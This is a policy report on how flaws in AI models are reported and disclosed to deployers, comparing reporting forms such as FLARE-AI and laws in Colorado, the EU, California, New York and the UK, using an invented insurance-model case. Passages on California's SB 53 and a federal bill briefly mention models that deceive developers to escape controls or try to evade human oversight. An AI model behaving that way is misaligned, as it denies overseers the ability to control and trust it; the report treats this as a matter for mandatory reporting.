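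The person reporting a flaw may be a researcher, a user or a deployer. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out where to send a report. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of flaw, and a flaw that affects several developers' models requires a separate report to each developer. Many people post ways around a model's safeguards on social media instead of reporting them. The reports developers receive often lack details they need, such as the model's version and whether the person used it directly or inside another company's product.

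### How software records vulnerabilities

Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has given publicly known software vulnerabilities their own identifiers. MITRE, an American non-profit, manages it. According to Cattell and colleagues, a full entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database now also gives standard names for the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score. The product names let a company check quickly whether it uses anything affected.

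AI models fit this system badly. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, so the language gap in the insurance case doesn't qualify. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. Researchers who found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector got a note from a coordination centre but no CVE entry.

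Entries are also rare for software that runs on the provider's own computers, as most commercial language models do. Users often can't see which version they are using, and once the provider has fixed the flaw, outsiders can't reproduce it.

### Extending disclosure from vulnerabilities to flaws

Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a process called coordinated flaw disclosure. It differs from the CVE system mainly because it starts from what the developer has promised about a particular model, instead of from one definition for all products.

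The developer first writes an extended model card with two parts. The "intent" sets out the model's purpose, with measurable targets where possible. In one of the paper's examples, the targets for a malware detector are to wrongly flag 0.1% of safe files and miss 10% of malicious ones, for any customer with more than 100 computers. The "scope" lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. Measurable targets make disputes easier to settle. If the insurance developer promised only to treat all writers equally, it could argue about how equal the treatment had to be. A rate of 3% would plainly break a promise to wrongly mark no more than 1.5% of any language group's valid claims.

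The card should cover the whole system, including any filters around the model. A language model's card might state that the model can produce hate speech, while the system's card states that a filter will block it. A deployer that buys the model without the filter needs to know which card applies.

A report then goes through up to four steps:

1. The finder submits sample inputs with outputs that the model should not have produced, and explains how they conflict with the card. A single sample is enough to start.
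2. The developer checks that the samples support the report.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within the scope and violates the intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report, including on statistical grounds.
4. The finder can appeal against a rejection to an independent panel.

Suppose an insurer submits 30 wrongly marked claims, all by non-native writers. The developer could reject the report because the insurer may have picked those claims from a pile of complaints, and 30 examples from one group don't show a difference between two groups. The panel could then ask the developer for its own figures and examine them in private if they were too sensitive to show the insurer. The insurer could also strengthen its case by rechecking 1,000 valid claims from each group. It would expect to find 30 wrongly marked claims by non-native writers and 10 by native writers, a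 gap of about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

The panel is the most useful part of the proposal for deployers, because it gives an outsider some way to test a denial against the developer's private results. Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which run reporting programmes for other companies, already offer appeals or mediation. But the developer has to agree to take part, and it still decides how much to promise in its model card. Cattell and colleagues themselves contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with Mistral's sparse one.

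They would also keep the samples from each accepted report and rerun them on later versions of the model. If a developer shared the results, its deployers could learn before switching versions that an old flaw had returned.

DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted a trial of the process in 2024. Participants received model cards and prepared statistical reports, developers responded, and independent experts settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the trial showed such evaluation is feasible at scale. However, Avijit Ghosh was an author of both papers, so this conclusion is not independent. A developer that volunteers for a public event may also be more cooperative than one facing an unwelcome report.

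### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, eight of which are in the table. CERT is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, and CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
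| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 |
| CERT | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 |

What each form accepts, shown in the second column, matters more to an insurer than the number of fields, which ranges from seven to 53. Three of the developers' four forms accept only vulnerabilities, and the fourth is for content that breaks OpenAI's policies. An insurer that discovered the language gap would have no obvious form to use at any of these companies.

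The survey identified five problems:

1. Finders often don't know that a reporting system exists or what will happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, for example.
2. The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways.
3. They collect different information, and often omit what a developer needs to reproduce the flaw.
4. Reports rarely travel further. Eight systems have some process for sharing them, but there is little evidence that developers tell competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
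5. Few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The others came from incident databases, coordination centres, safety and policy groups, and platforms that pay people to find flaws. People who find flaws wanted a short reporting form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on.

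None of the seven categories of expert was for companies that build products on someone else's model, although some of the organisations surely do so. That is reasonable for a form addressed to developers, but it means the design was not based on what a deployer such as an insurer would need to know.

### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI, the form that came out of this work, has eight steps. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question ends the normal process and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions sort reports into four types.

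| | Someone could exploit it | Nobody could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The language gap would count as a real-world incident as soon as an insurer had delayed somebody's payment because of it.

In the second step, the finder can give contact details and identifies the affected system. Later steps cover the flaw's impact, a description, the evidence and any plans to publish. In the eighth step, the finder can download the finished report or choose who should receive it. Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. A finder with more information can fill in up to 30 fields, including statistics and steps to reproduce the flaw.

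Academics pointed out during the consultation that a flaw can be minor for each person but serious for society, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society. This suits the insurance case well, since a late payment for a stolen laptop is a nuisance but 400,000 delayed claims a month are a large problem.

The software suggests recipients based on the models the finder names. These may include developers, government agencies, coordination centres and incident databases. Someone who found a flaw in four developers' models and also wanted to tell CERT and one database could send one report instead of filling in six forms. Each report has a machine-readable version that recipients can convert into their own formats. Public databases can receive less technical detail than developers.

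There is little evidence yet of how well the standard report form works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer wording and more "unknown" options. But Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, but no one is required to. Some researchers warned that near-identical reports could flood recipients, and small developers may struggle to adapt their software. The form also does not produce submissions in the formats that particular regulators require.

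### Subscribing to a model

Recipients could also choose which reports they get. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe a coordination centre that tags each report and sends it to everyone who subscribes to those tags. In their examples, Meta subscribes to "Llama 3.3", one of its own models, and government agencies subscribe to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". They credit the idea to an earlier paper by Longpre and others.

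A deployer could follow the models it uses in the same way. Suppose finders submit 600 reports a year about the insurers' model. If 5% of them concern insurance, an insurer that follows both the model and that use receives 30. If the centre sends out a report only after the developer or another expert has confirmed it, and a third are confirmed, the insurer receives ten a year, a manageable number.

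Such filtering requires common names for uses. Cattell and colleagues have suggested a catalogue that would give each common use of AI a code, much as the CVE system does for vulnerabilities. The filtering also requires reliable names for models, so developers would have to publish which version each alias currently refers to.

Attackers could also subscribe, so a centre should verify that each subscriber uses the model. Even then, it should leave out the steps to reproduce an exploitable flaw.

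The larger weakness is that a subscription reaches only those who know to sign up, and small companies without security staff are the least likely to do so. Under a legal duty to disclose flaws, the developer or host should automatically subscribe every customer to reports on the model versions that customer uses, and let the customer opt out.

### American sharing centres and databases

Somebody would have to run such a centre. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Similar centres already help companies in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare exchange information about threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

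Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the project "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, favours using the existing centres. Another body called AI-ISAC, apparently private, announced its launch in October 2025, according to KTLA's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

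A different federal project moved faster. On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and companies take part voluntarily. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the White House announced in July that it had set up the group.

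The clearinghouse brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, many of which are probably deployers as well. But it covers weaknesses that AI finds in ordinary software, so the language gap would be outside its remit. The White House's AI task force has similar priorities. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). Public discussion of the task force has left out CISA, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the agency's absence could make cooperation with critical infrastructure harder.

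CISA has a voluntary process that covers weaknesses in AI systems themselves. In January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with its partners in government and industry (CISA, 2025).

The Secure AI Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, would have had federal agencies record AI vulnerabilities in the national vulnerability databases. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It would have helped with attacks on models, but flaws that nobody can exploit would still have had to be recorded elsewhere.

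### The flow from developers to deployers

Almost all of these systems carry information from people who find flaws to developers, government agencies or public databases. A duty to warn deployers needs a system that carries information from developers to deployers.

Suppose one of the 2,000 insurers finds the language gap and reports it through FLARE-AI. The developer receives a clear report with the right version and good statistics, and fixes the flaw three months later. FLARE-AI's design includes status updates for the finder and the coordinating bodies, but nobody has to tell the other 1,999 insurers. If the developer finds the gap in its own tests, there may be no report, because no outsider has anything to submit.

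The process that Cattell and colleagues propose also has no step for notifying the companies that use the model, though its panel can recommend a mitigation or public disclosure in unusual cases. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through the supply chain, including when one company depends on another's model.

In conventional software, finders report vulnerabilities, and customers can then look them up in databases or read the supplier's security advisories. FLARE-AI can already convert its reports into two formats that suppliers use to inform customers: the Common Security Advisory Framework and the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, in which a supplier states whether a vulnerability affects its product. Turning a report into a notice is therefore a small technical step, at least for vulnerabilities. A notice about a flaw such as the language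 gap would also need to give the error rate and the conditions in which the flaw appears.

Developers should write a separate notice for deployers rather than forward the reports they receive. A finder's report may contain the finder's name, private conversations and instructions for an attack, and it usually can't include a date for the repair. The notice should have the same identifier as the report, so that an insurer that hears about the flaw from two sources can tell that it is the same flaw.

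### A sample notice

The table shows an invented notice, dated 4 June, for the insurance case and compares each part with the fields that Longpre and colleagues list for FLARE-AI.

| Part | What the notice tells insurers | Does FLARE-AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 3.1 and 3.2, directly or through a host, since 4 March. The alias "claims-latest" currently refers to 3.2 | Partly. The system is a required field, but the dates of service are not |
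| Conditions | The model wrongly marks valid claims in non-native English as suspicious more often than others | Yes, in the required description |
| Measured rate | 3%, compared with 1% of other claims. Your own instructions may change these figures | Yes, as optional statistics |
| Confidence | High. We tested 10,000 claims of each kind, and the true gap is probably between 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points | Yes, as optional statistics |
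| Severity | Usually low for one claimant, but high if the claim pays for urgent treatment. High overall | Yes, with separate ratings for individuals and society |
| Mitigation | Have a second person check marked claims before you delay payment | No |
| Past decisions | Reopen claims marked since 4 March | No |
| Next update | 9 June, when version 3.3 is due, with its test results | No. The nearest field is the finder's timetable for publication |
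| Contact | A named engineer and a telephone number | Partly. The finder can leave contact details |

FLARE-AI supplies most of the description of the flaw but very little guidance on what an insurer should do about it. The code is open source, so adding the missing fields would be easy. Filling them in is harder, because only the developer knows when the next version is due and which earlier versions share the flaw.

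The confidence and next-update fields would let a developer send a notice before it had finished investigating. In an earlier version, the developer might list its confidence as "moderate: one insurer's report, which we have reproduced on 1,000 claims of each kind" and promise better figures within a week. The insurers could start checking marked claims at once. Without those two fields, a cautious developer has a reason to wait until its account is complete, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

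A machine-readable copy of the notice would help insurers that use many models. Their software could compare the affected versions with those in use and alert whoever is responsible for claims. A host could similarly identify which of its customers are affected and forward the notice without giving the developer their names. Small insurers without such software would still need an email to a person who will read it.

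## Laws and bills that require developers to notify deployers

No general US law requires AI developers to notify deployers of known flaws. As Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, US companies have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Colorado and the European Union have passed laws requiring narrower disclosures to deployers, and other laws require reports to governments instead. How useful each law is to a deployer depends on what triggers the duty, how much the developer must know, who receives the notice and by when, what the developer may leave out, and who enforces the law.

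### Colorado's two statutes

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) came closest to requiring flaw notices. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance and similar matters. Its duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026, but *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) delayed them until 30 June 2026. The governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, before they took effect.

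The repeal and most of the replacement take effect on 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the old duties have therefore been in effect since 30 June. But only the attorney general could enforce them, and the court order in xAI's suit has suspended enforcement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old law "never implemented". The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), so the new law may also take effect without being enforced.

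| Point | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer's tests show that a deployed system has caused, or probably caused, unlawful discrimination, or a deployer credibly reports that it has | A material update, a substantial modification, or a change to the system's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation |
| Knowledge | Discovery or a credible report, after which the notice must cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Known limitations and risks. For the effects of an update, also what the developer should know |
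| Recipient | The attorney general, and all known deployers and other developers of the system | Each deployer |
| Deadline | Without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days | Within a reasonable time |
| Exceptions | Trade secrets, legally protected information, and anything that would create a security risk to the developer | Trade secrets and legally protected information |
| Enforcement | The attorney general only | The attorney general only, usually after 60 days to cure the violation |

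### The language gap under the 2024 act

The 2024 act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people on certain grounds, including national origin and limited proficiency in English. The language gap comes close to fitting this definition, but a developer could have argued that many non-native writers are proficient, or that the difference was not unlawful.

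If the act applied and the developer measured the gap on 1 March, it would have had to tell the insurers by 30 May. If it had waited the full 90 days, each insurer would have wrongly delayed about 600 more claims, or about 1.2 million across all 2,000 insurers.

Credible evidence of a flaw would not always have triggered the duty to notify. A report from an outside researcher or a claimant would not have started the notification period, although it might have led the developer to run a test that did. A developer that sold through a host also would not have had to notify customers it didn't know about.

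The act dealt fairly well with the worry that requiring disclosure discourages testing. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, so a developer that skipped an obvious test risked breaking the law anyway. A developer also had a defence if it found and corrected a violation through internal review, adversarial testing or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

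The wording of the trigger was a bigger problem. To send the notice, a developer had to conclude that its system had probably caused "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful. Sending it would have been close to admitting unlawful discrimination, which would have strengthened both the fear of lawsuits and the free speech objection.

The act might not have covered the insurance case. It exempted insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms in insurance, and the exemption also mentioned developers of AI systems that insurers use. On one reading, a developer is exempt whenever its customer is subject to the insurance law. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, suggests instead that the developer itself must be subject to that law, which few model developers would be.

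### What the replacement requires

The 2026 act applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about a person in one of seven areas, including employment, lending and insurance. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give each deployer documentation of the system's known limitations, including known risks and when it should not be used. The documentation must also describe the system's intended uses and the categories of training data, and explain how to monitor the system and review its outputs.

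The new act is weaker than the old one on flaws that developers haven't tested for, because legislators dropped both the duty of care and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" from the developer's obligations. For example, a developer that never compares its model's performance on native and non-native writers has no known language gap to document.

Its rules on delivery are better, because a developer may describe a change in public release notes but must also tell each deployer directly that it has published them. Such a rule would have helped a company that used Claude through Amazon Bedrock in September 2025, since the public status page did not mention Bedrock. Developers must also keep version identifiers, changelogs and copies of their notices for at least three years, which would help the attorney general establish when a developer told its customers about a flaw.

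The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the detailed rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require disclosures to give deployers "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of known limitations. An entry such as "improved consistency in claims sorting" would probably fail that test. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm that represents employers, expects that fuller disclosure could help employers decide which tools to buy. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

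#### A newly discovered flaw with no update

The act requires notice of changes to a system's "limitations". If the developer measures the language gap in February 2027 and doesn't change the model, it could argue that no notice is required, because the limitation has been in the weights since release and only the developer's knowledge has changed.

The insurers have the better argument. The documentation must include known limitations, so its required contents change when a new one becomes known. The list of things that require notice also includes updates and modifications as separate items, so the word "limitations" would add very little if it applied only when the developer changed the model.

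The definition of a material update may also help the insurers, because it includes revised documentation that is likely to affect the developer's stated intended use. If the developer revised its instructions to say that no insurer should delay a claim based only on the model's output, that revision alone might require notice.

But the August draft does not settle whether discovering a limitation counts as a change to it, and a developer that prefers silence can exploit that doubt. One sentence in the final rules saying that it does count would be enough. The rules could also define "a reasonable time", which an insurer might take to mean a week and a developer three months.

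#### Developers of general-purpose models

The act counts a company as a developer if it makes a covered system commercially available, or makes a component that it designs, markets or configures for use in one. It excludes a company whose component ends up in a covered system without its actual knowledge. Whether a company that makes a general-purpose model counts as a developer depends on how it sells the model and what it knows about its customers.

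| How the developer sells the model | Does it owe notice? |
|---|---|
| It markets the model to insurers for sorting claims | Yes, if claims sorting is a covered use |
| It contracts with a software company to supply the model for a claims product | Probably, as the maker of a component |
| It sells general access and does not know that anyone sorts claims with the model | Probably not |
| It sells a general chatbot whose terms forbid use in important decisions about people | No, unless someone markets, configures or intends the chatbot for such decisions |

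The last row is disputed. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, wants a general prohibition in the terms of service to be enough under the rules, without active monitoring. It also argues that a developer should keep its exclusion even if a customer configures the model for such decisions. Both requests are understandable, because a developer can't control every customer. But together they would let a developer escape the duty by forbidding a use and then not looking for it, much as a developer can avoid knowing about a flaw by not testing.

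In the insurance case, the developer tested its model on 10,000 claims of each kind, so it would struggle to convince a court that it didn't know anyone used the model to sort claims.

Many insurers would buy a finished product from a software company instead of using the model directly. The August draft calls such a company a "midstream developer" and gives the example of an application built on other companies' large language models. The company must reasonably obtain the upstream developers' documentation and make it available to its own customers. That would help the information reach insurers, but the draft refers to documentation and doesn't specify whether the company must also pass on a notice that arrives a year later. The company also has nothing to pass on if the upstream developer owes no documentation.

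#### Whether the insurance case is covered

The act lists "claims adjudication" among the insurance decisions it covers. But it excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, and the insurers' model is meant to flag suspicious claims. The exclusion also mentions controls "required under state or federal law", so an insurer could argue that the exclusion covers only anti-fraud measures the law demands. The 2024 act was clearer, because it excluded anti-fraud technology only when the technology wasn't a substantial factor in an important decision.

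If the act does cover claims sorting, the developer probably owes notice even though insurers are largely exempt. The new exemption treats insurers and their affiliates as complying with the act but no longer mentions their developers. However, the act does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, such as health insurers, or to their "business associates" for services to them. A developer that handles patients' data for a health insurer would often be a business associate, and would then not owe notice about the delayed surgery claim, the most dangerous error in the insurance case.

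These complications would not arise if an employer used the same model to screen job applications, so Colorado's new law protects job applicants from this flaw better than it protects claimants.

#### Secrets, cure periods and shared fault

A developer may protect its trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information the deployer needs for its notices to consumers. The August draft would also require the developer to cite its legal authority for withholding information and to explain enough to meet the act's requirements without revealing the secret. A notice that gives the language gap's error rates and omits the insurer's archive would comply. The old act's exception for security risks is gone, although the attorney general could presumably accept a notice that leaves out the steps for exploiting a flaw.

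Before suing, the attorney general must give a developer 60 days to cure a violation, if a cure seems possible. This requirement expires in 2030 and does not apply to knowing or repeated violations. A developer that measured a flaw and hid it would seem to have violated the act knowingly. But Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, wants the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones. Under that definition, a developer could hide a single flaw until the state noticed, notify deployers within the 60 days and pay nothing.

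The state may not often notice violations. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require two fifths of one employee's time. Deployers and consumers cannot sue under the act itself.

The provisions on fault may do more to encourage warnings. When someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the court must divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $50,000, and the court finds the developer 80% at fault because it knew about the language gap and didn't warn the employer. The developer would owe $40,000 and the employer $10,000. If the developer had sent a notice that the employer ignored, the shares might well be reversed. The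 developer also can't use its contract to shift its share to the employer, because the act voids terms that make one side cover the other's liability for discrimination, at least when the deployer uses the system as the developer intended.

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that want to build it into their own systems, and to keep that documentation up to date. If a high-risk AI system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires its provider to correct it and inform its deployers.

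| Point | Article 53 | Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys |
| Trigger | Release of the model, and later changes that make the documentation out of date | A system that does not conform to the Act |
| Knowledge | No separate standard | The provider considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not conform |
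| Recipient | Companies that intend to build on the model | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Also the authorities, if the system poses a serious enough risk |
| Deadline | None for volunteering news of a flaw | Immediate correction, with no separate deadline for telling deployers |
| Exceptions | Trade secrets, and open-source models that pose no systemic risk | None specific to the notice |
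| Enforcement | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | National authorities, with the same maximum for most companies |

Only Article 53 applies now. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, delaying Article 20 by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

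#### Documentation for companies that build on a model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a general-purpose AI model's documentation to give companies that build the model into their own systems a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include error rates or flaws discovered after release.

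A developer that learned of the language gap would therefore have to decide from the general word "limitations" whether to add it to the documentation. Even if it did, Article 53 requires the developer only to make the documentation available, not to send it to anyone.

Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to publish a contact address and to answer requests, normally within 14 days, from companies that need information to understand the model or meet their own legal duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain this promise, but Article 53 still binds both companies.

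An insurer can't ask about a specific gap it doesn't suspect, but it could ask every month whether the developer has discovered any new limitation that affects the sorting of claims. A signatory that answered "no" while holding the test results would be making a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent. Regular requests like this are probably the closest thing to a flaw notice that a small European company can now get under the Act.

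#### Correction of high-risk systems

Article 20 looks much more like a duty to send flaw notices. The duty begins when the provider has reason to think something is wrong, so a company can't avoid it by declining to investigate strong complaints. But it applies to the provider of the finished system, who may not be the developer of the model.

In the earlier hiring example, the provider is the bank that built the recruitment tool, so Article 20 would require it to inform its own human resources department. The model's developer would have no duty under that article. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. The bank could insist that the agreement require notice of flaws, if it had the bargaining power. The EU has postponed Article 25's requirement too.

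Article 20 probably would not cover the insurance case. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling.

### Duties to report to governments

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a catastrophe that the model helped cause, a loss of control that injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

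New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large developers, which will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

European law similarly requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice gives signatories 2 to 15 days to file an initial report, depending on the harm.

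An insurer would not learn about the language gap through any of these duties, because the gap is far too mild to trigger them. Deployers would learn of even a grave incident only if the developer or an official chose to tell them. California will publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the reports it receives, but a deployer could not use it to check whether its own model was affected.

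It makes sense to send this kind of report to a government, because deployers can do little about a model that deceives its developer during internal testing, and an official can keep the details from attackers more easily than 2,000 customers can. But such a law is not a substitute for telling deployers about the flaws they can mitigate.

Other US laws apply to companies generally. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product. That might include a developer whose model card still promises equal treatment after the developer has measured a gap in treatment. But the commission would act after the deception, and its general power doesn't require anyone to send a notice.

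### Federal bills

A bill before Congress in September 2026 would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. It would fill a gap because it would apply before anyone had suffered harm. However, it covers dangerous behaviour, so companies would probably not have to report a difference in error rates. Another Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. This could lead to better testing, but the evidence would again go to the government.

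The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a duty to warn. It would create a federal product liability law for AI systems and make developers liable for harm caused by their failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about dangers they knew or should have known about. It would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability to deployers, which could weaken the "as is" clauses that small companies have to accept.

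The bill sets no deadline for a notice and doesn't specify what it must contain, so a developer would have to predict what a court would later consider adequate. The pressure to warn would depend on people discovering that a model had harmed them. The "should have known" standard would make it riskier to avoid testing. But the bill wouldn't stop claimants from using a notice as an admission, so a developer that feared lawsuits might still hesitate to write one.

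### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It is voluntary and addresses both developers and "system operators", the organisations that deploy a model or system in their own infrastructure. An insurer that ran its own claims sorter would be a system operator.

Under the code, developers are to notify operators of security updates and, where they cannot provide an update, to have other ways of reducing the risk. If a developer identifies a threat that it cannot resolve, it must tell operators so that they can plan for it. The code also recommends that developers share the findings of their security tests and help operators evaluate changes to a model, for example by letting them try a new version early.

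Under the code's provision on unresolved threats, an operator should hear about a problem even when the developer has changed nothing and has no repair to offer, a case that Colorado's act leaves open. A leaked warning is also most dangerous in this case. The code doesn't prescribe how much technical detail the developer must give, so a developer can send a mitigation without disclosing the method of attack.

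ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard does not by itself make the duties compulsory, but a large customer can write it into a contract, and an auditor can check a developer against its individual provisions. A small insurer could cite the standard in one line of a contract instead of negotiating its own clause on notices.

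Both documents are about security, so they would not cover the language gap. They also set no fixed deadline for notifying operators, and a developer that has promised nothing to its customers faces no penalty for ignoring either document.

### How the designs answer the objections

| Design | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Discouraged testing, in part, through the duty of care and the defence for developers that find and cure violations | Liability and free speech, because the notice came close to admitting unlawful discrimination |
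| Colorado's 2026 act | Trade secrets, because a developer can withhold them but must still explain the limitation | Discouraged testing, because developers must document only known limitations |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Trade secrets, and too many notices, because companies consult documentation or ask for what they need | Buyers who don't know what to ask, because the developer need not send out news of a flaw |
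| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Too many notices, because only a breach of the Act's requirements triggers the duty | Discouraged testing by the model's developer, because the duty falls on the provider of the finished system |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Cost to small developers, and help to attackers, because the heaviest duties fall on large companies and few people see the reports | The danger of a central store, and the deployers' own need for a warning |
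| AI LEAD Act | Discouraged testing, in part, through the "should have known" standard | Liability, because a notice could still serve as evidence against its sender |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Help to attackers, because developers can warn operators without describing the attack | Reputation, because a developer that stays silent can still look better than one that follows the code |
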